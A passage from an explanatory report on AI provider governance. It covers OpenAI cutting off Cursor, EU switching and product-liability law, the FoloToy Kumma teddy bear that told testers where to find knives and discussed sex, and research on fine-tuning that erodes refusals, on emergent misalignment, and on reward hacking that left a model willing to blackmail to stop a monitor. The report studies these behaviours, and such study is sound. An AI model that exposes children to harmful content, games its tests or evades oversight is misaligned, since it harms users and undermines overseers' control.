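The same reasoning would have justified Anthropic in cutting off Cursor in 2026, since SpaceX also makes competing models. Anthropic could also have cited its terms, which bar customers from building products that compete with its services. That restriction is broader than OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models. In January, Anthropic had cut off xAI engineers who were using Claude through Cursor. Yet hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add computing capacity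 for Claude in Cursor.

| | Anthropic and Windsurf, 2025 | OpenAI and Cursor, 2026 | Anthropic and Cursor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of the coding company | OpenAI, which never completed the purchase | SpaceX | SpaceX |
| Decision | Restrict access to Claude | End the contract and withhold newer models | Add capacity for Claude |
| Stated reason | It would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI | Earlier violations by Musk's companies | None |
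| Notice | Less than five days | 76 days, then an extension | Not applicable |

Anthropic didn't explain why it treated Cursor differently from Windsurf. State of AI notes that Claude is the most heavily used model family in Cursor and that Anthropic has been buying computing capacity from SpaceX since May. IDC also considers the computing deal a plausible reason. If they are right, a provider is least likely to enforce its terms against a customer it depends on. This is a serious weakness in using contracts for safety, because such customers tend to be large companies with many users.

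An outside check would have made OpenAI's decision easier to accept as a safety measure. For instance, OpenAI could have published the conditions that any large reseller of Astra must meet and let an independent auditor decide whether SpaceX met them. SpaceX would then have known what to change, and OpenAI would have found it harder to use the conditions against a competitor that had met them.

### How much Cursor depended on OpenAI

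Truell said OpenAI's models accounted for about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic. He had a reason to play down the loss, and "traffic" could mean requests or tokens. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how many people the cutoff would have affected. With a million equally active daily users, 5 percent of the traffic could come from 50,000 developers who use only OpenAI's models or from several hundred thousand who use them occasionally. Most of the occasional users could have switched easily, but those who used only OpenAI's models would have had to rebuild their workflows around another model.

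The 5 percent figure also covers only models Cursor already offered, so it can't measure how much going without Astra would hurt Cursor. If Astra had been clearly better at coding than anything else in Cursor, some developers might have moved to Codex even though they had rarely used OpenAI's older models.

Cursor was still well prepared to lose OpenAI's models, though losing Claude would have been much worse. It had Claude, Grok and its own Composer models, and would have had 76 days to move a small part of its traffic to them. In *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, Constantin (2026) cites Grok 4.5 as a reason OpenAI had less leverage than it seemed to.

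A small company with a single provider is in a weaker position. A cutoff meant to prevent one kind of harm can cause another in products that depend on the model. Fennick, the invented veterinary startup, sends all its traffic to OpenAI. If it lost access, it would have to rewrite its prompts for another model and retest the drafts on its 400 past cases. Its arithmetic check would still catch many wrong doses, but the new model would make different mistakes, and a startup in a hurry could miss some of them.

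Cursor's customers couldn't have foreseen the cutoff, because the clause that allowed it was in a contract they had never read. State of AI advises companies to ask their software vendors whether a model provider can cancel after a change of control, and how much notice the provider must give. A vendor that promises its customers 90 days' notice can't be sure of keeping that promise if its provider has promised it only five days.

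### What EU switching rules offer

Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given cloud customers the right to move to another provider or to their own machines. The old provider can require at most two months' notice. After that, it has to help with the move, normally within 30 days, keep the service running in the meantime, and let customers take their data. From January 12, 2027, it can't charge for the switch.

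A provider owes these duties to a customer that chooses to leave, and as Constantin points out, the rules don't protect a customer whose provider ends the contract. They don't require OpenAI to keep supplying a company it wants to drop. The two-month limit caps the notice a customer must give, so it doesn't guarantee the customer two months' warning from its provider. A customer that has received a termination notice could still request a switch while its contract lasts, which should help it get its data out in an orderly way.

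The Act covers services supplied to customers in the EU, so Cursor, an American company, probably couldn't have used it against OpenAI. Its definition of a cloud service refers to shared computing resources that customers can use on demand. A hosted model seems to fit that definition, though the Act doesn't specifically mention model APIs.

If Fennick were in Amsterdam and the Act applied, it could take its stored prompts, the models' answers and the vets' corrections, and use them to test or fine-tune another model. It couldn't demand the weights of OpenAI's model, because the Act lets providers keep their trade secrets and intellectual property. A LoRA file from fine-tuning that model would be useless without those weights.

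The Act also restricts unfair terms that one business imposes on another, and presumes that a right to terminate at unreasonably short notice is unfair. But this protection applies only to contracts about access to data, and only to terms the other side had no real chance to negotiate. A custom agreement like Cursor's would be unlikely to qualify. Fennick would have a better argument because it accepted standard terms, but it would still have to show that a contract for a model's answers is a contract about data.

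Competition law can sometimes force a dominant company to supply a competitor. The European Commission generally considers dominance unlikely below a market share of 40 percent. Menlo Ventures put OpenAI's share of business spending on model APIs at 31 percent and Anthropic's at 55 percent, so a European coding company would have a stronger case if Anthropic dropped it than if OpenAI did.

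## A talking teddy bear built on an OpenAI model

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore toymaker that sells Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. By default, the bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate its answers. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had found that Kumma would tell users where to look for knives and would talk about sex at length.

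### What the testers asked and heard

PIRG published the results on November 13 in its annual toy-safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). The researchers bought four AI toys, but one couldn't stay online long enough to test. The other three were Kumma; Miko 3, a small wheeled robot; and Grok, a stuffed rocket from the company Curio that is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. The researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour.

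Kumma, running on GPT-4o, gave likely places to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. It suggested looking for knives in a kitchen drawer or a countertop block, and said the user should ask an adult for help.

Kumma's best-known answer, a four-step explanation of how to light a match, came from Mistral's Large model, so no safeguard at OpenAI could have stopped it. The testers had switched the bear to that model through FoloToy's web interface, which let owners change models. Later coverage tends to leave out the switch. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), for example, mentions the match advice as background to OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy. Murray and colleagues don't report putting the same question to GPT-4o, so we can't tell from this answer which model was safer.

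In brief exchanges about adult topics, Kumma usually gave a little information and changed the subject. Asked what cocaine is, it called the drug very harmful and suggested talking about something fun. But in one long conversation on GPT-4o, which began with the cartoon character Peppa Pig and ideas for a date, a researcher mentioned the word "kink", and Kumma listed several kinds and asked which the user would most like to explore. In other long conversations, it described sexual practices in detail and brought up role-play between teachers and students and between parents and children, which the researchers hadn't mentioned.

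OpenAI had acknowledged this weakness in August 2025, when it wrote that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". One likely reason is that the toymaker's system prompt makes up most of the model's input at the start of a conversation but perhaps only a few percent an hour later. Much of the rest is the model's own earlier answers, which make similar answers more likely. Miko 3 mostly avoided the problem because it retained almost nothing from one question to the next. A researcher told it his favorite color, immediately asked for it back, and got no answer.

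Murray and colleagues reported examples, not failure rates, and the toys' answers varied between attempts. They also acknowledged that a child would be unlikely to ask the most explicit questions the way their researcher did. The tests therefore show what Kumma could say, but not how often a child would hear it.

### The suspension and the return to sale

OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy "for violating our policies". *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, a December 2025 Ars Technica article, dates the suspension to one day after PIRG's report, which would be November 14, but OPB's November 20 story dates it to "earlier this week", which would be November 17 at the earliest. FoloToy also stopped selling its AI toys.

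Kumma went back on sale after a week-long internal audit. FoloToy said it had upgraded its content moderation and added new safety rules on its servers, according to Particle's *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows*. The bear's web interface now listed versions of GPT-5.1. KnowTechie's *OpenAI lets the problematic AI teddy bear back in* took this to mean that OpenAI had reinstated FoloToy, but Particle notes that neither company had confirmed it. The listing is weak evidence of reinstatement, since a developer can also reach OpenAI's models through a cloud company that resells them.

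PIRG tested the bear again in December 2025 and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. When PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had changed its filters, its rules and apparently its model at about the same time, so these results can't show which change worked.

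Toys from other companies did worse. A plastic bunny from Alilo gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, although the company had promised a "rigorous" review after the first year. A stuffed panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives.

### Where someone could have stopped it

OpenAI trained GPT-4o for a general audience and told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models. The model is arguably faulty because its safeguards weaken over an hour of conversation, but not because it explains sexual practices to an adult. OpenAI had known about the weakening for about three months when PIRG published its report.

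OpenAI's usage policies, the next safeguard, require developers to "keep minors safe" and forbid exposing minors to sexual or violent content. They don't forbid children's products, even though OpenAI doesn't accept young children as users of its own products. Murray and colleagues asked OpenAI why it lets other companies offer products to young children when it won't do so itself, and OpenAI referred them to the policies.

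A rule like this works only if the provider knows which customers make toys. PIRG also tested this, and Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that it applied for developer accounts as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Futurism's *Model Behavior* reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked no substantive questions, and only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms in under 15 minutes each. Stricter wording doesn't help much if the provider doesn't check its customers. Gadget Review reports that Google bans the use of its Gemini API in products for under-18s, but Miko robots and BubblePal stuffed animals use it anyway.

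OpenAI also told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations and gives developers tools for detecting harmful content. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether developers have to use those tools. In Kumma's case, OpenAI acted after outsiders had bought the toy and published what it produced. A month later, OpenAI was still checking whether Alilo used its API.

OpenAI could probably have found Kumma earlier. A sexual conversation in a log doesn't reveal the user's age, but developers normally send their system prompt to the provider with every request. If FoloToy's prompt told GPT-4o to play a friendly teddy bear, OpenAI received that instruction thousands of times. OpenAI could search system prompts for signs of a children's product and test the products it finds. The search would miss developers who leave out the word "toy" or who buy access through a reseller.

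FoloToy controlled the system prompt and the product's own filters. The evidence about both is indirect because toymakers disclose little about their models, testing or guardrails. More than 100 organizations and experts complained about this in a letter described in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* (2026). Unlike the Curio and Miko toys, Kumma had no setting for the user's age, and FoloToy's website did not claim strong guardrails.

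FoloToy could also have tested the bear properly before selling it. PIRG found the failures by talking to Kumma for up to an hour, and a week's audit was enough to remove the ones PIRG had reported. FoloToy wasn't unusually careless for its industry. Common Sense Media (2026), which reviews children's media, judged 27 percent of the outputs from the AI toys it tested unsuitable for children, and all of those toys had guardrails.

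PIRG bought Kumma from FoloToy's own website, bypassing the shop that is normally the last check on a toy. Shops that sell other AI toys have become stricter only recently. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 Amazon removed toys from eight brands and said that brands need its approval before selling AI toys. Miko was one of the eight, although PIRG's latest tests had found improvements in its robot. *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 4 eBay banned children's toys that connect to a companion chatbot.

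Retailers' screening has a poor record. Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks AI toys that don't meet its certification requirements. Yet Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*, reports that Walmart was among the shops selling a plush cat that described massacres and sexual violence to testers from NBC News, and that it agreed to remove the toy only after NBC contacted it.

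### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that whether an output does harm depends on information the model often doesn't have. Their main example is a phishing email, whose text can be identical to an honest marketing message because the harm lies in the link the sender adds later. They concluded that defenses against misuse belong mostly outside the model, such as in email filters.

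An explanation of how to light a match is useful to an adult on a camping trip but dangerous for a four-year-old. FoloToy knew that Kumma was a teddy bear, but the model had only the text it received. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warns its clients in *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line* that one model can behave very differently in a teddy bear and a shopping assistant.

Curio's rocket is close to a natural experiment. Its privacy policy listed OpenAI among the companies that might receive a child's data, yet the rocket stayed within its limits in long conversations. If it ran on a model like GPT-4o, Curio's own work made the difference. But Murray and colleagues couldn't determine which model it used, so the evidence is only suggestive.

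The essay is mainly about people who misuse a model on purpose, and a child talking to a bear isn't doing that. In an earlier essay with the philosopher Seth Lazar, Narayanan and Kapoor credited a model's training with protecting against accidental harm. A version of GPT-4o that still avoided unsafe answers after an hour of conversation would have made every toy built on it safer, including toys from companies that did no testing, and no toymaker could have made that change to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no test of GPT-4o alone could have certified Kumma as safe, but that doesn't mean OpenAI could have done little to make it safer.

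### Testing the whole chain

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) propose studying how a product's components affect one another, a process they call a cascade. Each component affects the next, and the effects can add up, cancel out or produce behavior that no component shows alone. They also look at cascades by stakeholder, since each company usually sees and controls only its own components.

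One of Neumann and Singh's examples is a workplace support chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". The software retrieves recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a second AI service classifies the case as a crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a passing moment of stress. They argue that current audits tend to miss how this happens, because tests of a model leave out the other components and tests of a finished product can reveal a bad result without revealing its cause.

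PIRG recorded a case in Miko 3 where a speech recognition error carried through to the chatbot's answer. A researcher said "Hey Miko, dance", and the speech recognition transcribed this as "CS GO Dance". The chatbot then explained a dance move in Counter-Strike: Global Offensive (CS:GO), a shooting game for players aged 17 and over. The same mishearing occurred with the user's age set to five. The answer was reasonable for the words the chatbot received, so a tester who typed questions directly into the model would never have found the fault.

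Neumann and Singh offer only research directions and report no experiment of their own. For a bear like Kumma, a test based on these directions would start by recording every stage: the child's audio, the transcript, the full prompt with the conversation so far, the model's raw answer, the filter's decision and the words the bear speaks. Testers would then change one component at a time. With three models available, the system prompt on or off, the filter on or off, and short or long conversations, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations.

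Suppose the testers use conversations that always go wrong with no safeguards. With the system prompt alone, 10 percent still go wrong, and with the filter alone, also 10 percent. If the two safeguards fail independently, using both should leave

$$0.10 \times 0.10 = 0.01$$

or 1 percent. If the test finds 6 percent instead, the safeguards tend to fail on the same conversations, perhaps because both miss a topic that develops gradually. Separate tests of the prompt and the filter wouldn't reveal this. Nor would a small combined test. In 50 conversations, the testers should expect half a failure at 1 percent and three at 6 percent, which chance could easily blur. They would need several hundred conversations for the combination that families actually use.

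Short tests can also miss problems that appear in longer conversations. If each reply has a 1 percent chance of being unsuitable, the chance of at least one unsuitable reply is about 5 percent in a five-reply test and about 45 percent in a 60-reply conversation. The gap is wider if the risk grows during the conversation, as it seems to have done with Kumma.

FoloToy could run most of this testing itself, but it would depend on OpenAI to tell it when the model changes and would have to repeat the test after each change. The simplest way to reduce the testing would be to remove the menu for choosing a model. That would cut the number of combinations to test from 24 to 8 and prevent parents from switching the bear to an untested model.

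### Who is liable in the European Union

OpenAI's standard terms make the developer responsible for its product, as they did for Fennick, the invented veterinary startup, but a contract between two companies can't take away an injured child's claim. In the EU, that claim will increasingly depend on the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date, so bears sold in 2025 stay under the 1985 rules. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence.

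The revised directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. A component can be intangible, and the term includes a "related service", meaning a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions. Kumma needs a hosted model to hold a conversation, so the model very probably counts as a component.

Suppose a six-year-old in Lyon gets burned in 2027 after following a new talking bear's instructions for lighting a match. The parents can sue the bear's manufacturer. The court would ask what safety people are entitled to expect, given the product's foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A stuffed toy that explains how to strike a match would be hard to defend. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the parents can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative, or, if there is neither, the company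 that stored and shipped the bear.

A seller becomes liable if the parents can't identify any of these companies and the seller doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of their request. The same applies to an online marketplace that leads an average consumer to believe it is the seller. These rules matter for cheap toys. Stan (2026) reports in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* that the BBC tested a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message about self-harm, and nobody could find out who made it.

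The model's maker is liable if the model was defective and made the bear defective. It escapes liability if it can show that the defect came from the bear's design. That defense looks strong for the match instructions, because a general-purpose model should be able to explain matches and the toymaker chose to put it in front of a child. It looks weaker for a model whose safeguards fade in long conversations, especially if its maker has said so publicly. Where both companies are liable, the parents can recover the full amount from either one, so they would have good reason to pursue OpenAI if the toymaker had no money. The companies then divide the cost between them, and their contract terms matter only at that stage.

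Under the directive, a court can also order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include prompts and logs, and presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that its own later updates introduce, so a toymaker that swaps the model in bears it has already sold can't defend itself by showing that they were safe when they left the warehouse.

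Kumma's sexual conversations would be harder to sue over. The directive covers physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data. PIRG's results came from its own researchers, not from an injured child. A toymaker could also argue that the bear only supplied information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing a harmful health tip didn't make a newspaper defective. A bear that composes its answers with software seems different from a newspaper, but courts haven't settled the question. The EU's AI Act imposes separate duties on companies and doesn't replace these claims for compensation.

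### The US position

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law. Under an influential restatement of that law, the maker of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the maker substantially participated in building it into a product and doing so made the product defective. Selling API access to a stranger probably isn't substantial participation, but a joint project might be, such as the collaboration OpenAI and the toy company Mattel announced in 2025.

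Courts have only begun to apply these rules to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The judge also let the family pursue Google as an alleged component maker. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can't automatically order a toy recalled, and nearly all recalls are voluntary, according to Murray and colleagues. According to Giella, California will ban certain companion chatbot toys for children under 16 for four years from January 1, 2027, and New York will ban certain chatbot toys for children 12 and under for five years from February 22. Neither ban appears to depend on how well a toy performs in tests, so Kumma's better results in 2026 may not keep it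 on sale in those states.

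## Experiments in which fine-tuning weakened a model's safeguards

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can weaken the model's refusals for every user from the first message. It can do this even if all the training examples are harmless. In contrast, Kumma's safeguards weakened during long conversations, but every new conversation started with the model as OpenAI had trained it.

### Why harmless training can undo refusals

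Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal of ordinary fine-tuning as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

This is the pretraining loss, counted only over the desired answers a_i in the m examples, given each system prompt s_i and user's message u_i. Training searches for the change Δθ to the base model's weights θ that lowers it most. Suppose Fennick, the invented veterinary startup, fine-tunes a model on its corrected notes. Two versions of the model that write the notes equally well will have the same loss, even if only one of them still refuses to help someone make a poison, so minimizing the loss does nothing to correct a model that starts to refuse less often.

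Fine-tuning weakens refusals because the model uses the same weights for every task. The fine-tuning examples all show a request followed by a direct answer, so training on them makes direct answers more probable in general. *DataShield* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments, harmless fine-tuning made models more compliant overall but didn't impair their ability to recognize harmful requests.

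Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, before and after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples. When the fine-tuned model received a harmful request, its signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but its signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. Copying the final layer's activity from the original model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9 percent of the original's margin in favor of refusing, but this result is less informative than it looks because the final layer's activity almost completely determines the next word in any language model.

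In a simpler and more convincing test, Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned model begin every answer with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". In a version that had received extensive safety training before fine-tuning, this cut compliance with harmful requests from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without changing any weights. The phrase contains no information about what is dangerous, so the model had probably kept most of what it needed to refuse such requests.

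### Harmless data, from 2023 to 2026

Qi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, both now long out of date. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models with one pass through Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary requests and answers. They also trained Llama 2 on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for training models to discuss pictures.

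| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on Alpaca, that is a rise from about 18 of the 330 requests to about 105. In every case, safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally increased the loss of safety, so two startups with the same data could end up with quite different models.

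Guo and colleagues found a much larger effect in 2026. After they trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on 100 Alpaca examples, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 6.2 to 75.4 percent. But the training was harsh, with five passes through the data, and it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6 to 55.0 percent. With 5,000 examples the score fell to 28.0 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so a company that did even basic testing would be unlikely to release that model.

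In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council fine-tuned models in a way closer to what a business would do. They used low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) on four small models and tracked whether each one improved at its task. On tasks with checkable answers, safety generally worsened in the first two passes through the data and then improved. By the end, two models with 8 billion weights were about as safe as when they started, one with 4 billion was safer, and only the smallest was less safe on average.

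The Canadian team also found that some apparent harm was a measurement error. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a dangerous request with a single letter, which the automated judge, Llama Guard, often marked as unsafe. A model that answers this way has lost some of its usefulness, but its answer doesn't help anyone cause harm.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can therefore seriously weaken a model's safeguards, but it doesn't always, and a developer can't predict the result from the content of the data alone. All of these tests used small or old models, so they don't show whether fine-tuning removes refusals as easily from the leading models of late 2026.

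### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training on a narrow set of bad examples could make a model's behavior worse in unrelated areas, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in January 2026 as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

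Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user requested Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without being asked to and without warning the user. When they asked the fine-tuned model about other subjects, it sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers.

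The most quoted rate, about 20 percent of answers, comes from eight questions the team selected afterward because they produced interesting behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though it would still be alarming in a product with a million users.

Betley and colleagues used two main controls. A model trained on secure code didn't become misaligned, so training on code alone wasn't the cause. They also found no emergent misalignment in a model trained on examples where the assistant wrote insecure code because the user had asked for it for educational purposes. This suggested that the misalignment depended on whether the assistant seemed to be harming an unsuspecting user.

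Dubiński and colleagues later trained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples used as the second control. They found significant misalignment when the test questions included cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational, but not with ordinary questions.

Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues measured. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) notes that it mainly affects answers to innocent questions and leaves answers to harmful ones largely unchanged. A developer that tests only whether its model refuses dangerous requests could therefore miss it. Fennick's notes contain sound medical advice, so the startup has more reason to worry about the loss of refusals. A company that trains on unreviewed code or on medical advice scraped from forums has to worry about both problems.

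### Internal features and repair

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, reproduced the result and extended it to wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Each set again had 6,000 examples. Models trained on wrong answers became misaligned, while models trained on correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong advice, which is harder to spot when checking data by eye, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

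To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had 2.1 million. They compared the average activity of each feature before and after the bad training and kept the 1,000 that had risen most. They then tested whether each of these features affected behavior by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activity:

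$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here h is the activity at one layer, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. A positive α turns the feature up and a negative one turns it down.

Of the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment, the top one was most active on text quoting morally questionable characters, and the team named it "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The team attributes this to the many kinds of characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Fine-tuning can easily make bad code more probable by making a malicious character more prominent, but that character also behaves badly in other contexts.

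In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Turning up a single feature produced misalignment rates as high as 62 percent. The team searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination, which fits OpenAI's explanation well.

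Repair seemed to require little data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent. On a broader set of tests, though, some bad behaviors hadn't fully returned to their original levels after more training, and the model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code.

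Dubiński and colleagues retrained misaligned models on as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard test, but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt asked them to answer in a Python string, as in the original coding data. A developer that retrained its model this way and repeated only the standard test would wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

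### Has the effect shrunk?

Replications published in 2026 reached different results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open-weight models. To separate the effect of training on insecure code from the degradation that fine-tuning ordinarily causes, they subtracted the results of a matching model trained on secure code. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both training runs: DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large models with more than 200 billion weights. Three more became misaligned in one run.

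Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four large models on the same code data. GPT-4o scored the models' answers to Betley's eight questions from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better-aligned answers.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
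| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

In both families, the gap between secure and insecure code was wider for the newer model. The gap was 52 points for GPT-4.1 and 28 for GPT-4o.

The most recent test, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, is more encouraging. The team, at ETH Zürich, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. If a model showed a behavior in a share r of its answers before training and r′ after, its score for that behavior is

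$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now always behaves badly. Ministral-3-14B had the highest average score, 0.565, though part of this may reflect lost ability. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B (0.079) and Qwen3.8-27B (0.001), had the lowest.

Neither low score proves that newer models are resistant. Gemma-4-31B still scored 0.425 for deception. If it had deceived in half its answers before training, that score would mean a rise to about 71 percent. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and the team's LoRA setup adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so the fine-tuning may have changed this model less than the others. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

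Emergent misalignment hasn't clearly shrunk. It varies greatly between models and was still large in some models from 2025 and 2026. Outsiders can hardly test for it in the strongest closed models. According to *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4.1 is the largest frontier model the public can fine-tune through OpenAI's service. Not offering fine-tuning on a newer model is an effective safeguard, whatever OpenAI's reason.

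### Reinforcement learning

Many developers now adapt models with reinforcement learning, as Cursor and Harvey did. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a study from Amazon and Duke University, found that it can be much gentler on refusals. They examined models trained on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. The training goal was

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

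The first term is the average reward, where f is 1 for a correct answer y to question x and 0 otherwise. The second is a penalty, absent from ordinary fine-tuning, that grows as the new model π moves away from the starting model π_ref, and β sets its size.

Across five sets of harmful requests, reinforcement learning lowered the harmful share of answers by an average of 3 percentage points, while supervised fine-tuning raised it by 25. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the supervised models were public models that other teams had trained on different data. On the largest set, the harmful share also rose somewhat for the team's own 32-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model, from 9.9 to 15.7 percent. It reached 27.5 and 50.3 percent for the two supervised models built on the same base.

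Cho and colleagues also show mathematically when safety should hold steady during reinforcement learning, which gives more weight to answers that earn more reward. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are unsafe. If safe and unsafe answers earn the same reward, the unsafe share stays at 10 percent. If unsafe answers earn enough extra reward to double their weight relative to safe answers, their share becomes 0.2 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 18 percent.

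A badly designed reward can weaken a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in areas such as health and car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) of the AI safety organization Redwood Research used a more realistic flaw. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass only by cheating, and included hints about how to cheat in the prompt.

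Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment with simulated conversations and two office scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, and in the other, it could frame a colleague. Only the models that had learned to cheat became more misaligned. Repairing the flawed tasks prevented this change, as did a training prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this case. However, Jose and Stastny note that another team's replication found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

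The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by first training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described this kind of cheating as compatible with good behavior. The model then spoke favorably of cheating when asked, but after reinforcement learning it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's stated views to predict what later training will do to it.

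This evidence is mixed for Tenet, Harvey's legal model. Reinforcement learning and LoRA both tend to preserve a model's refusals, but Tenet's reward came from another language model's grades, not from an automatic check. Harvey could run the same safety tests on Tenet and the unmodified Kimi K3 to find out whether refusals weakened.

### What a provider or startup can do

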